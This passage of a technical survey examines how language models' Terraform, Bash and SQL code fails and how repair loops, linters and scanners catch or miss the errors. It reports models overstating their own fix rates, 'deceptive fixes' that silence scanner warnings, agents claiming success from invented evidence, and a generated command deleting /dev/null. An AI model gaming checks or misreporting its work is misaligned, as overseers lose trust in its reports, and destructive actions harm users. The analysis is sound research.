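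The calculation simplifies by giving every visible failure the same chance of repair. On that assumption, GPT-5's Spack recipes should have kept improving towards 100%, because a recipe that doesn't install always produces an error. In practice, models fix the easy errors first, and those left after ten rounds are mostly ones they can't fix. The CloudFormation plateau must also have come from persistent or newly created errors, since cfn-lint could detect every error in the count. The calculation also overstates success by treating every repaired program as correct, as the half-finished C programs from Kjellberg and colleagues' loop showed.

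### What GPT-4o gets wrong in Terraform

How many Terraform errors a checker can catch depends on what models get wrong. The main evidence comes from IaC-Eval, a 2024 benchmark of 458 AWS tasks, each with a plain-language request and rules the result must meet. GPT-4 solved 19.36% of them in one attempt. Sonar contrasts this with the same model's 86.6% on a set of Python tasks.

Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, found that only 59% of the benchmark's reference solutions passed Terraform's plan step, and that the rules for 117 tasks contained errors or were too strict, for example because they fitted only the reference solution. The researchers corrected these problems and replaced the live connection to Amazon with LocalStack, which imitates Amazon's services on a local computer. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable.

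In the corrected version, a script first has to get through `terraform init`, which downloads the provider's plugins, and `terraform plan`. A second program then compares the planned resources with the rules for the task. GPT-4o's results with no help were as follows:

- 288 of the 458 scripts (62.9%) failed at init or plan.
- 46 (10.0%) got through plan but broke the task's rules.
- 124 (27.1%) passed both tests.

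The 288 failed scripts contained 774 errors. The researchers sorted them by hand:

| Error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Argument that the schema doesn't allow | 326 | 42.1% |
| Required argument missing | 140 | 18.1% |
| Block that the schema doesn't allow | 104 | 13.4% |
| Required block missing | 64 | 8.3% |
| Resource type that doesn't exist | 44 | 5.7% |
| File that Terraform can't find | 23 | 3.0% |
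| Syntax or format error | 12 | 1.6% |
| Other | 61 | 7.9% |

GPT-4o made almost no syntax errors in Terraform. About 95% of its errors were schema violations, which a static check can catch. Nekrasov and colleagues also sorted the same errors by likely origin and found that 65.0% were factual mistakes, such as invented arguments, and 26.5% were omissions.

The researchers also checked whether the model's knowledge was out of date. They searched the AWS provider's changelog for each of the 326 unsupported arguments and found that only 17 had once been valid. They classed the other 309 as hallucinated, which probably overstates how many the model made up, because their rule counts any argument without a deprecation notice. One of their own examples is `set_identifier` in a record that splits web traffic by weight. This is a real argument for that type of resource, so the model probably put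 it inside the wrong block. Terraform would report that the argument "is not expected here" whether it was invented or misplaced, and wouldn't show where it belongs.

### Supplying the schema before the first attempt

Since most of the errors come from gaps in the model's knowledge of the schema, Nekrasov and colleagues tried to fill the gaps in advance. Here they added information to the prompt and gave the model one attempt at each task, with no repair loop.

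The simplest method searched the AWS provider's documentation for the five passages most similar to the request. A more elaborate one used a knowledge graph, a database that links each resource to its arguments, blocks and an example. It found the relevant resources through the same search and then supplied their required arguments with types and descriptions. Later versions added optional settings that suited the request, used descriptions that a language model had rewritten, or followed links to related resources. These are the results on 457 tasks:

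| Information supplied to GPT-4o | Passed plan | Met the rules, of those that passed plan | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 72.9% | 27.1% |
| Five passages of documentation | 70.2% | 74.8% | 52.5% |
| Knowledge graph | 80.3% | 72.8% | 58.4% |
| Graph with matching optional settings | 84.2% | 74.0% | 62.4% |
| Graph with rewritten descriptions | 83.2% | 75.3% | 62.6% |
| Graph with related resources | 80.3% | 75.2% | 60.4% |

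Success rose from 27.1% to 62.6%. The documentation passages and the basic graph used about the same amount of text, so the graph's advantage probably comes from its better organisation. The version with related resources had the longest prompts and solved some complicated tasks that the others missed, but it added unneeded resources to simple tasks.

These gains are probably larger than a user would see in practice. The researchers built the knowledge base from the 199 resource types that occur in the benchmark, so the search had far fewer to choose from than the AWS provider offers.

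Almost all of the improvement is in the first column of the table. Agreement with the request stays between 72.8% and 75.3% whatever information the model receives. A schema doesn't show which resource the user needs. Even if every script got through plan, overall success would stop at around 75%, because the rest would still fail the rules.

Plan caught 288 of the 334 failures (86%) among GPT-4o's unaided scripts. Repairing every error that plan caught would still leave success below 90%, the limit given by the simple formula, because a script that fails at plan can also contain a silent error that shows up only once the script is valid.

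The failures that remain are mostly errors of choice. Nekrasov and colleagues classified 42 of them:

- In 14 cases, the model used a resource that didn't fit the request.
- In 12, it left out a resource that the request needed.
- In 10, it chose an outdated resource.
- In 6, it chose the right resource but set it up wrongly.

Some of these failures are debatable. One prompt asks for a serverless cluster for MSK, Amazon's message-streaming service, "with 3 broker nodes". GPT-4o created an ordinary cluster, which the benchmark counts as wrong, but the request is contradictory because users of the serverless version don't choose the number of brokers. In another case, the model left out the setting that makes an environment a web server, although this is the default in Terraform's AWS provider. The true share of scripts that don't do what the prompt asks may therefore be somewhat smaller than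 a quarter.

### Valid scripts with security problems

Hase and colleagues, at Mitsubishi Electric, ran the full repair loop on the 458 IaC-Eval tasks with 11 models, mostly from 2025. After each attempt, they checked the script with the `init` and `validate` commands of OpenTofu, a tool compatible with Terraform, and gave any errors back to the model. Each model had up to five attempts per task.

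The feedback loop worked well on the errors it could detect. Some of the newer models reached pass rates of 80 to 90%, even on complex tasks, and the difference between easy and hard tasks shrank with each retry. These were not the strongest models of their time (the OpenAI models, for instance, were mostly "mini" versions), so the current leading models would very likely do better.

The researchers then ran Checkov, a security scanner for infrastructure code, on the results. It checks each resource against rules, such as that a database must encrypt its data or that a firewall must not admit the whole internet. The scripts typically broke about 5 to 15 rules each, depending on the difficulty of the task.

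Newer models did no better here. GPT-5.1-codex-mini's scripts had 3,440 violations, against 3,056 for the older GPT-4o-mini and 2,227 for CodeLlama, a small open model from Meta. This is mainly because newer models create more resources, and each resource adds rules that a script can violate. Checkov also can't read scripts with parsing errors, so the weakest models' worst scripts aren't counted. Of GPT-5.1-codex-mini's violations, 777 were of medium or high severity and none were critical.

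A feedback loop that uses `validate` as its checker can't reduce these numbers, because an open firewall is valid Terraform. Not every violation is a real danger, though. *GenIaC SecBench*, a dataset of scanner results for 12 models, shows that code from Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule about cleaning up failed uploads to a storage bucket, which mostly concerns tidiness and cost.

It is less clear whether the scripts met the request. Hase and colleagues had GPT-5.1 score each script from one to five, and most scripts from the newer OpenAI models got a five. These scores look better than Nekrasov and colleagues' plateau, but the two studies used different measures. A model judging a script may be more lenient than a fixed rule, and GPT-5.1 comes from the same company as the models it scored highest. The scripts also left out more of the resources in the benchmark's reference solutions as tasks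 got harder.

### TerraRepair: scanner findings as feedback

*TerraRepair* (Mengistu, Di Rocco and colleagues, 2026) tested returning scanner findings to the model on two collections of deliberately insecure Terraform code, using Checkov and a second scanner, Trivy. On the AWS code, a single prompt with no tools fixed only 26.6% of Checkov's findings and 44.8% of Trivy's. The fix rate in the model's own reports was 44.8 to 73.6 percentage points higher than the rate the scanners confirmed.

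TerraRepair is an agent that, before it answers, retrieves the resources the faulty one refers to, consults the installed provider's schema and reruns the scanner on its proposed repair. With these tools it fixed 78.4% of Checkov's findings and 72.4% of Trivy's, and the gap between claimed and confirmed fixes shrank to under 5 points. Daniel Vaughan's *TerraRepair and Tool-Grounded IaC Repair* (2026), a summary of the paper, adds that the agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and could make at most ten tool calls per finding.

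The most informative experiment removed one tool at a time, on the AWS part of one collection with Checkov as the scanner:

| Tool removed | Change in confirmed fixes |
|---|---|
| Schema lookup | −21.7 points |
| Lookup of related resources | −15.6 points |
| Rerunning the scanner | −1.1 points |

The last figure, for the rerun, is smaller than the normal variation between runs. A rerun that repeats the original finding gives the agent no new information. A schema lookup, by contrast, supplies the correct names, and a lookup of related resources supplies values the repair must refer to. The Spack result fits this explanation, because `spack audit` gave the model details that it couldn't easily find in the build logs.

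Confirmed fixes are confirmed only by the scanner. Mengistu and colleagues checked whether a sample of the AWS repairs solved the security problem, and 78.9% did. According to Vaughan, two language models made these judgments, and they agreed with each other only moderately. If the sample is representative, TerraRepair actually solved about 60% of the findings.

In the rest of the confirmed fixes, the warning disappears but the problem probably doesn't. *TerraProbe* (2026), a study of such repairs, calls these deceptive fixes. It describes nine for a single Checkov rule, all involving a permission policy with a wildcard, a symbol that stands for every resource. A tool that works out the effective permissions before and after the repair would have caught them. In *TerraProbe*, 83.3% of repairs cleared the finding they targeted, but only 39.6% produced a successful plan. The study recommends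 accepting a repair only after a full rescan and a successful plan, with a review of the security intent for sensitive rules.

A repair can also change the wrong setting. In an example from *IaC-Guard-V* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to a scanner finding by switching off a server's public internet address. The change was valid and looked like a security improvement, but the finding was about a different setting. Rerunning the scanner should catch this kind of mistake because the original finding would still be there, but a person who only reads the change might approve it.

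### When a finding should go to a person

When TerraRepair lacks information that only the people running the system have, it stops and passes the finding on. According to Vaughan, it did this for 25.4% of findings, and in 82.7% of those cases the missing item was something outside the code, such as the identifier of an encryption key, a certificate, a password or the place where logs should go.

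For example, Claude Opus 4.6's code in *GenIaC SecBench* broke a Checkov rule that a network firewall should encrypt its data with a customer-managed key. To comply, the configuration has to name the key. If the company has such a key but the code doesn't mention it, the model can only guess. A made-up identifier in the right format can pass both `validate` and the scanner, and the mistake may not show until `apply` or even later. If the company has no key yet, someone has to decide who may use the new one and who pays for it.

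Another 12.5% of the findings that TerraRepair passed on had used up all ten steps. In some of these, the scanner's message didn't identify which condition the repair had failed to meet. A clearer message or a few more steps might have fixed some of them, but extra rounds can't supply a key identifier that isn't in the code.

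## Bash: commands that parse and still fail

Terraform can compare a file with the provider's schema before it changes anything. Bash has no schema to check commands against, because most of them are separate programs, each with its own options. The shell only splits a line into words, looks for the program named by the first word and passes it the rest. An invalid option therefore shows up only when the program runs, and Bash's default settings hide some of the failures that follow.

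### What a failed command reports

`bash -n` reads a script without running it and reports broken syntax, such as a missing quotation mark. It accepts `find /workspace --older-than 60`, even though `find` has no such option.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested how well checks can catch invalid shell commands before they run. The test set has 1,986 valid commands and 7,944 invalid ones, split equally among nonexistent programs, broken syntax, invalid long options such as `--older-than`, and invalid short options. `bash -n` and a lookup of the program's name caught everything in the first two groups and rejected no valid commands, but they missed all the invalid options. Comparing the options with lists taken from each program's help text and manual page caught 91.6% of the invalid ones, but the full check also rejected 10% of the valid commands because the lists had gaps. The groups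 are equal by design, so the results don't show what share of a model's real mistakes each check would catch.

Even a perfect list would show only that an option exists. It wouldn't catch a mix-up of `-amin +60` and `-amin -60`, for example.

Once a command has run, an automatic loop relies mainly on its exit status, where 0 means success. This signal is unreliable for Bash scripts because, by default, a script continues after a failed line and returns the exit status of the last command it ran. If the third line fails and the last line is `echo Done`, the script exits with 0.

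The same happens within a pipeline, where `|` passes one program's output to the next. The pipeline's status is that of the last program alone. In an example from the tutorial site Baeldung, `cat` tries to read a file that doesn't exist and pipes its output to `echo hello`. `cat` prints an error, but `echo` succeeds, so the pipeline does too.

A nonzero exit status doesn't always mean an error. `grep`, which searches text, returns 1 when no line matches and 2 when an error occurs. The documentation of Oil, a newer shell, criticises using the exit status for both failure and a plain "no". A repair loop that treats every nonzero status as an error will ask the model to fix a search that correctly found nothing.

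Current agents still run into the pipeline problem. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 fix bugs in a project whose instructions named a test folder that no longer existed. The test program ended with an error, but the shell reported success because the agents had piped the output through `tail` or `head`, which show only the last or first lines. In 64 of 80 runs, at least one such call ran no tests, and Claude Code didn't flag any of these calls as an error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the agent's first check of its repair ran no tests.

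The agents usually noticed, because the output still showed that the folder was missing. They fixed the bug in 79 of the 80 runs, although Sonnet needed about two extra tool calls per run. A simpler loop that checked only the exit status would have stopped after the first empty test run and returned an untested repair.

### What `set -euo pipefail` changes

Many guides recommend starting a script with `set -euo pipefail`. With `-e`, the script stops when a command fails. With `-u`, using an unset variable is an error. With `pipefail`, according to the GNU Bash manual, a pipeline returns the status of the last command in it that failed, or 0 if they all succeeded.

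An example in jmmv.dev's *shell readability strict mode* (2018) removes a user from a list. This is a simplified version:

```bash
grep -v "$user" users | sed "s/old/new/" > users.new || exit 1
mv users.new users
```

`grep -v` keeps the lines that don't contain the name, `sed` edits them, and `mv` replaces the old list with the new one. The `|| exit 1` after the pipeline ends the script if the pipeline fails. But if a model gives `grep` an option that doesn't exist, `grep` prints an error and outputs no lines. `sed` then processes the empty input and returns 0, so the script continues and `mv` replaces the list with an empty file.

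`pipefail` prevents this, because the pipeline then returns `grep`'s error status. But it also makes the script stop when the user to remove is the only one on the list. The correct result is then an empty list, and `grep -v` returns 1 because it has no lines to keep.

`-e` has similar gaps. The Wooledge wiki's *Why doesn't set -e do what I expected?* lists several:

- In `local var=$(command)`, a failure inside the brackets is lost, because `local` itself succeeds.
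- If a script reads a list from another command with `< <(command)`, a failure of that command doesn't stop the script, which continues with an empty list.
- `expr 1 - 1` correctly prints 0 but returns a failure status, so the script can stop for no good reason.

Oil's documentation adds that when a script calls a function in an `if` condition, failures inside the function no longer stop the script. *when bash scripts bite*, a post on the trading firm Jane Street's blog, criticizes most advice on the subject for leading people to paste the line in blindly.

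In the runs that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied, `pipefail` would have preserved the test program's failing exit status. It wouldn't have restored the error messages that Haiku discarded in 16 of its 38 runs by adding `2>/dev/null`. It can also raise false alarms with `head`, which stops reading after a few lines and may kill the program still writing to it.

### One script, three checks

This script should delete the log files in a directory that the user names. `$1` stands for the first argument:

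```bash
#!/bin/bash
dir=$1
cd $dir
rm -f ./*.log
echo "Logs removed"
```

It has two faults, both in the third line. Nothing stops the script if `cd` fails, and `$dir` has no quotation marks. ShellCheck, a static checker for shell scripts, looks for common mistakes like these and gives each kind a code number. The three checks give these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| `bash -n` | No complaint, because the script parses |
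| ShellCheck | Two findings on line 3: the unguarded `cd` (SC2164) and the missing quotation marks (SC2086) |
| Run with `/srv/logs` | Deletes the right files, exit status 0 |
| Run with `/srv/old logs` | Prints an error from `cd`, deletes the wrong files, prints "Logs removed", exit status 0 |

In the last case, Bash replaces `$dir` with its value and then splits the result at the space, so `cd` receives two arguments, `/srv/old` and `logs`, and fails with "too many arguments". The script keeps running in the directory it started from and deletes the log files there.

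Running the script reveals the fault only if the test uses a name with a space, and by then the files are gone. ShellCheck finds the fault without any input, and its messages suggest `cd "$dir" || exit 1`. The repaired script passes ShellCheck but can still delete the wrong files. If another script passes it an empty argument, `cd ""` succeeds in most versions of Bash without changing the directory. `set -u` doesn't help, because an empty variable still counts as set.

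*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that work in a terminal, describes an agent running GPT-5 that made much the same mistake. The agent had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder whose history the version-control program Git records. It searched for the repository and passed the result to `cd`, which printed nothing. The search probably found no repository. In that case, the command that extracts the folder name returns `.`, the current directory, and `cd .` succeeds without going anywhere, so a guard after `cd` wouldn't have helped. The agent assumed it was in the repository and wrote every page in the wrong place. The first error appeared 21 steps later, when `git add` reported that there was no repository.

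### What models get wrong in single commands

In February 2025, Westenfelder and colleagues tested 11 models, none newer than 2024, on one-line commands. Their dataset, NL2SH-ALFA, has 300 requests, each with two different correct commands. GPT-4o scored highest, at 74%, while Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 12%.

They identified three ways in which the translations failed:

- **Output format:** the model adds an explanation or formatting marks around the command.
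- **Wrong utility:** the command uses a program that can't do the task.
- **Invalid syntax:** the command isn't valid Bash.

For small models, the first was the most common. Using a short program to extract the command from the first code block raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's score from 26% to 58%, but barely changed GPT-4o's. The problem can come back in a repair loop. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement* (2025), most models marked their Bash code properly in the first round, but after a round of reflection they often mixed it with explanations, and the researchers had to extract the code by hand.

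The first word of a command determines which utility runs. Westenfelder and colleagues measured the probability Llama 3.1 8B assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) of the correct commands. The first token was, on average, about 10,000 times less probable than the ones that followed. Once the model had the right utility, it usually got the options and arguments right too.

This suggests forcing the model to begin with a real program name. With that constraint, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 46% to 51%, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 61% to 8%. The low probability of the first word may also have less to do with choosing a utility than it seems. A model that tends to open with a sentence or a formatting mark will give any program name a low probability as the first word. A correct command can also start with several different words, which spreads the probability among them.

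A wrong first word is the hardest of the three mistakes for a repair loop to correct. If the program doesn't exist, the shell reports "command not found", but if it exists and does something else, there may be no message at all. Loops that return only syntax errors, as *SLMFix* (2025) does for Bash, miss both cases.

In one test, Llama 3.1 8B was asked to remove all empty folders below a certain directory. It wrote a correct `find` command and then added `; rm -f /dev/null 2>&1`. `/dev/null` is a special file that discards whatever is written to it, and many programs rely on it. Deleting it corrupted the container in which the benchmark ran. The command is valid Bash, and `rm -f` gives no error when it succeeds, so a loop that relies on error messages would not have caught it.

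### Deciding whether a command is correct

A benchmark for shell commands needs correct reference answers, and these are hard to get right. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the first benchmarks that ran the model's command and a reference command in separate containers and compared the results. Westenfelder and colleagues later checked its 224 pairs of request and command by hand and rejected 113, including 11 duplicates. Of the other 102, 67 had a reference command that didn't do the task or didn't run, 57 had a request that was impossible or too vague, and 32 had a fault in the test environment, such as a missing file. Some had several of these faults.

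Requests are often ambiguous. *NL2CMD* (Fu, Teng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "merge file A with B in folder C", where folder C could be where B is or where the result should go.

Different commands can also do the same thing. `grep -w foo bar` and `cat bar | grep -w foo` print the same lines, and `awk` and `sed` scripts that look quite different can often do the same job. Conversely, a single character can reverse a command's meaning, as with `+60` and `-60`. Comparing the text of two commands is therefore a poor test of whether they do the same thing. No general method can prove that two commands are equivalent without running them, because Bash is a full programming language.

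Running them helps, but correct outputs can differ too. For the request to print the disk usage of the current directory, Westenfelder and colleagues compare `du -s .` with `du -d 0 -h`. Both are right, but one prints a plain number and the other a rounded size with a unit. They tried several methods on 300 pairs of equivalent commands and 300 pairs that weren't:

| Method | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
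| Compare the commands as text | 73% |
| Ask GPT-4 whether the commands are equivalent | 76% |
| Run both and compare the outputs as text | 82% |
| Run both and have GPT-4 compare the outputs | 95% |

The 95% is probably too high for the cases that matter most. The researchers made the non-equivalent pairs by matching commands from different requests, so most pairs were unrelated. Telling `+60` from `-60` is harder, particularly in a test directory where both list the same files. The 74% for GPT-4o comes from a cheaper method that was right 90% of the time and mostly erred by rejecting equivalent commands, so the true score may be somewhat higher.

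### BashBench and BashCoder-R1

BashBench includes longer scripts as well. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BashCoder-R1*, assembled 773 tasks that call for a single command and 179 that call for a script. They report five metrics:

- **SyntaxPass:** the share of programs that `bash -n` accepts.
- **RobustWarnRate:** the share of those accepted programs in which ShellCheck finds anything.
- **RobustPass:** the share of all programs that pass both checks.
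- **FuncRate:** the share that pass a functional test written for the task.
- **FullRate:** the share that meet all the requirements at once.

The researchers also trained their own model, BashCoder-R1, starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In the last stage of training, the model wrote several programs for each task and received a reward for each. Half of the reward depended on a clean ShellCheck result, 30% on valid syntax, 20% on a written plan in the right format, and none on whether the program did the task.

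These are the results for single commands, in percent. RobustWarnRate is left out because it follows from the columns on either side:

| Model | SyntaxPass | RobustPass | FuncRate | FullRate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 84.2 | 22.0 | 89.9 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92.4 | 33.0 | 93.0 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9 | 50.8 | 92.9 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.2 | 40.1 | 93.0 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 97.6 | 45.4 | 93.0 | 43.7 |
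| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.8 | 67.9 | 93.0 | 65.3 |
| BashCoder-R1 | 100.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 90.0 |

And for scripts:

| Model | SyntaxPass | RobustPass | FuncRate | FullRate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.5 | 13.4 | 87.2 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.0 | 12.3 | 90.5 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 97.2 | 28.5 | 92.2 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 92.7 | 21.8 | 89.4 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 25.1 | 12.9 | 36.3 | 12.9 |
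| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.8 | 58.7 | 91.1 | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.9 | 63.1 | 89.4 | 60.9 |
| BashCoder-R1 | 95.0 | 79.3 | 93.9 | 73.2 |

Nearly every model passes about nine in ten functional tests, which is hard to believe. Llama 3.2 1B reaches 89.9% on this benchmark, compared with 12% on NL2SH-ALFA. It even passes more functional tests than syntax checks, although a one-line command that doesn't parse can't run. Either some tests accept a command that does nothing, or the two checks extracted the code from the answers differently. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the tests and revised those that failed, and although the researchers reviewed them all by hand, many may be too easy. However, 54 of the single-command tasks fail for every model because of strict rules on format or timing, which is why seven models have the same score, 93.01%.

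The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on ShellCheck, the tool that supplied half of BashCoder-R1's reward. Without the final training stage, the model's FullRate was 63.1% on single commands and 42.5% on scripts, but its FuncRate was at most 3.4 points lower than with it. The training taught the model to avoid ShellCheck's findings, which is useful, but the results are weaker evidence that the scripts do the task more often.

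A single finding of any severity fails a script, and some findings are minor. DeepSeek-V3.2's script for counting lines by file type passed its functional test but lost the point for a `read` command without `-r`, which matters only if the input contains backslashes.

Yu and colleagues gave the general models one attempt, without showing them ShellCheck's findings. Since the messages are specific and often include the correction, a repair loop would probably close much of the gap, but it could also introduce new errors. In another of DeepSeek-V3.2's scripts, ShellCheck flagged the variable `$grep_opts` because it wasn't in quotation marks. If the variable holds two options, such as `-r -i`, quoting it turns them into one argument that `grep` rejects. The right fix is to store the options in an array, a variable that holds a list.

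### An update script that restarts after a failed update

Yu and colleagues' main example is a script for PlexConnect, an application that runs as a background service on a Mac. The request was to check the application's Git repository for updates and, if there were any, to stop the service, download them, restart the service and show its log. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote a script that looks reasonable at first sight. Its update steps come down to this:

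```bash
sudo launchctl unload "$service"
git pull
sudo launchctl load "$service"
cat PlexConnect.log
```

`launchctl` is the program that manages services on a Mac. Suppose that the new version conflicts with a change somebody has made locally:

1. The first line stops the service.
2. `git pull` reports a conflict, returns a failure status and leaves conflict markers in the application's files.
3. Bash carries on and starts the service from those files.
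4. `cat` prints the log and succeeds, so the script returns 0.

The service is now broken, or at best not updated, but the script still exits with status 0. `bash -n` accepts the script. ShellCheck has a rule about an unguarded `cd`, but none about an unguarded `git pull`. A test with a working network and no local changes would pass. The script also had other faults, including a placeholder path, `/path/to/plexconnect`, and no fallback if the service failed to stop.

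Adding `set -e` would replace one failure with another. The script would stop at the failed `git pull`, after shutting the service down but before restarting it, so PlexConnect would stay off. Restarting is harmless after a network error, because the old files are intact, but not after a conflict. A good script needs to handle these two cases differently, and a test run won't produce an error message that shows this unless somebody makes the download fail on purpose.

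BashCoder-R1's version starts with `set -euo pipefail` and adds `|| true` to the command that stops the service, so the script doesn't exit if the service was already off. Its plan also calls for a check after each important step.

### Several rounds of feedback

In 2023, Yang and colleagues gave models up to ten turns on each of 200 Bash tasks, letting them run commands and see the output. GPT-4's success rate rose from 34.0% with one attempt to 48.5%, and GPT-3.5's from 34.5% to 46.5%. On the study's SQL tasks, GPT-4's rate rose from 9.1% to 73.7%. Success levelled off in the later turns, when models often repeated earlier commands. Some of the plateau on Bash probably comes from the faulty test pairs, since even a correct command fails if the reference is wrong.

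The loop in this experiment also stopped as soon as the command was correct, an advantage that a user doesn't have. When GPT-3.5 had to decide for itself when it was finished, it scored 20.5% or 28.0% on Bash, depending on the prompt, both below its score for a single attempt. On SQL, the same two prompts did better than the loop that stopped automatically, so poor self-judgment doesn't fully explain the Bash scores. Yang and colleagues suggest that Bash tasks, which often have several steps, benefit more from planning than from reacting to errors.

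Newer agents are much better at using error messages. In an example from *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to order a tablet through a company's system. Its first commands fail because of misplaced quotation marks in the order data, and later ones fail because it uses the wrong web addresses. Each failure produces an error, and the agent responds by writing the data to a temporary file to avoid the quoting problem and trying other addresses until it places the order.

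Zhao and colleagues looked at what happens when agents don't recover. They studied 1,184 failed runs on 89 terminal tasks, with seven models, mostly from 2025, in three agent programs. For each run, annotators identified the error that decided the outcome and its cause:

| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acting on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| Lacking knowledge of a tool or subject | 24.0% |
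| Ignoring a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Choosing a sound plan but carrying it out wrongly | 8.8% |
| Obstacle in the environment | 8.8% |
| Misreading a command's output | 4.4% |
| Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

The decisive error typically came at step 7, but its first visible sign appeared around step 16. By about step 12, half of the runs had passed the point after which the agent never recovered. In many of these runs, an error message that appears only when something breaks comes too late to help.

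An agent can misread even an immediate, accurate error message. In one run, an agent using Gemini had to set up a shared folder at `/srv/shared`. It ran `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research` and got the message `sudo: not found`, which means only that `sudo`, the program that runs commands with administrator rights, isn't installed. The agent concluded that it wasn't allowed to create the folder and built it somewhere else. But `mkdir` had already worked, because `&&` runs the second command only if the first succeeds.

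Visible error signals were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%), but agents reacted to at least one signal while recovery was still possible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed ones. This doesn't prove that reacting caused the success, because the tasks that agents failed may also have produced less useful messages. Reacting didn't guarantee success either. In 24% of failed runs, the agent detected a problem but kept repairing the wrong thing for a median of 21 more steps. In 26%, it claimed success based on invented evidence, usually from about the point where recovery became impossible.

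## SQL: errors the database reports and errors it does not

Unlike Bash, a relational database checks names against its schema before it runs a query, so it reports a column name that doesn't exist. Most wrong queries, however, use only names that exist and return a wrong result without an error message. The queries in this section only read data, so a failed attempt wastes little more than time.

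### Two queries on two small tables

A shop has a table `customers`:

| id | name | city |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | Oslo |
| 2 | Ben | Bergen |
| 3 | Chloe | Oslo |
| 4 | Dan | Bergen |

and a table `orders`:

| id | customer_id | total |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 40 |
| 12 | 1 | 25 |
| 13 | 3 | 60 |

The user asks how many customers have placed an order. The answer is two, Ada and Chloe. Suppose the model writes:

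```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT client_id) FROM orders;
```

SQLite, the database system that most studies of generated SQL use, reports the error `no such column: client_id`. A model that has the schema in its prompt will almost certainly replace `client_id` with `customer_id`, and the next run returns the correct answer, 2. The query's logic was already right, so correcting the name is enough.

Now suppose the model writes this instead:

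```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id;
```

The join produces one row for each matching pair of customer and order: Ada with order 11, Ada with order 12 and Chloe with order 13. `COUNT(*)` counts these rows and returns 3, a plausible number for a shop with four customers. The correct query counts each customer once, with `COUNT(DISTINCT c.id)`. An ordinary repair loop stops at the incorrect query because the database reported no error. A model that reviews the query anyway might notice the mistake from the wording of the question, but the result does not indicate one.

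*Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (Shen, Wan and colleagues, 2025) examined queries that GPT-3.5 wrote inside a system called MAC-SQL. It found 79 errors in table or column names and 10 cases of counting the wrong thing. A repair step that returned the database's error messages to the model left 24 of the name errors but 9 of the 10 counting errors. None of the five repair methods tested left fewer than 7 counting errors.

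### How common each kind of error is

The full study covers four systems that turn questions into SQL, running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues tested them on BIRD and Spider, the two most widely used benchmarks for this task. Each benchmark pairs questions about a database with reference queries, and a generated query counts as correct if it returns the same result as the reference. The researchers sorted 4,602 queries that failed this comparison by hand, which took about 840 person-hours, and arrived at 27 types of error in seven categories. One category holds queries that turned out not to be wrong. The other six have these shares of the errors:

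| Category | Example | BIRD | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | `YEAR(x)`, a function that MySQL has and SQLite lacks | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Schema | A column that belongs to a different table | 7.5% | 11.5% |
| Logic | `=` where a subquery returns several values | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Convention | A search for `legal` in a column that stores `Legal` | 13.4% | 12.9% |
| Semantic | Counting rows where the question asks for distinct items | 36.1% | 17.7% |
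| Other | Mostly queries that need a complete rewrite | 37.9% | 56.5% |

Only the first two categories normally stop a query from running, and together they make up about 10% of the errors on BIRD. In the third, SQLite compares with only the first value that the subquery returns and reports no error. Finding errors in the fourth takes knowledge of the data but not of the question, so a program can look for them. To find semantic errors, someone has to compare the query with the question.

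With better models, the database fails to report an even larger share of the errors. When MAC-SQL ran on GPT-4o instead of GPT-3.5, its errors on BIRD fell from 786 to 448, and only 17 of the 448 (3.8%) were syntax or schema errors. But cases of `=` used with several values rose from 15 to 22. In the experiment by Hong and colleagues, a similar share of wrong queries (3%) raised an execution error.

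Even a missing column doesn't always raise an error. Take a request for the orders of customers in Bergen:

```sql
SELECT id FROM orders
WHERE customer_id IN
  (SELECT customer_id FROM customers WHERE city = 'Bergen');
```

The table `customers` has no column `customer_id`, but a subquery may refer to columns of the outer query, so the database takes `customer_id` from `orders`. It then compares each order's customer number with itself and returns all three orders, although nobody in Bergen has ordered anything. Shen and colleagues found the same mistake in a query about bank clients. SQLite can also accept a column name that doesn't exist, because it treats an unknown name in quotation marks as text.

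### Correcting the errors that raise a message

Correction works well for errors that the database reports. In *LitE-SQL*, Piao, Lee and Park (2025) trained small models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to use these error messages. Each model first learned to write SQL from a question and a list of relevant columns, then trained on pairs of queries, one successful and one failed, with the error message included in the input. In use, the system runs an ordinary repair loop.

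The execution errors fell into four types: syntax errors, "no such column", "no such table" and everything else. "No such column" errors were the most common before correction and fell substantially afterwards. The larger models almost eliminated "no such table" errors, and the 7-billion-parameter model removed all its syntax errors on BIRD. Accuracy on BIRD rose most in the first round of correction and less in each later round, as with Terraform.

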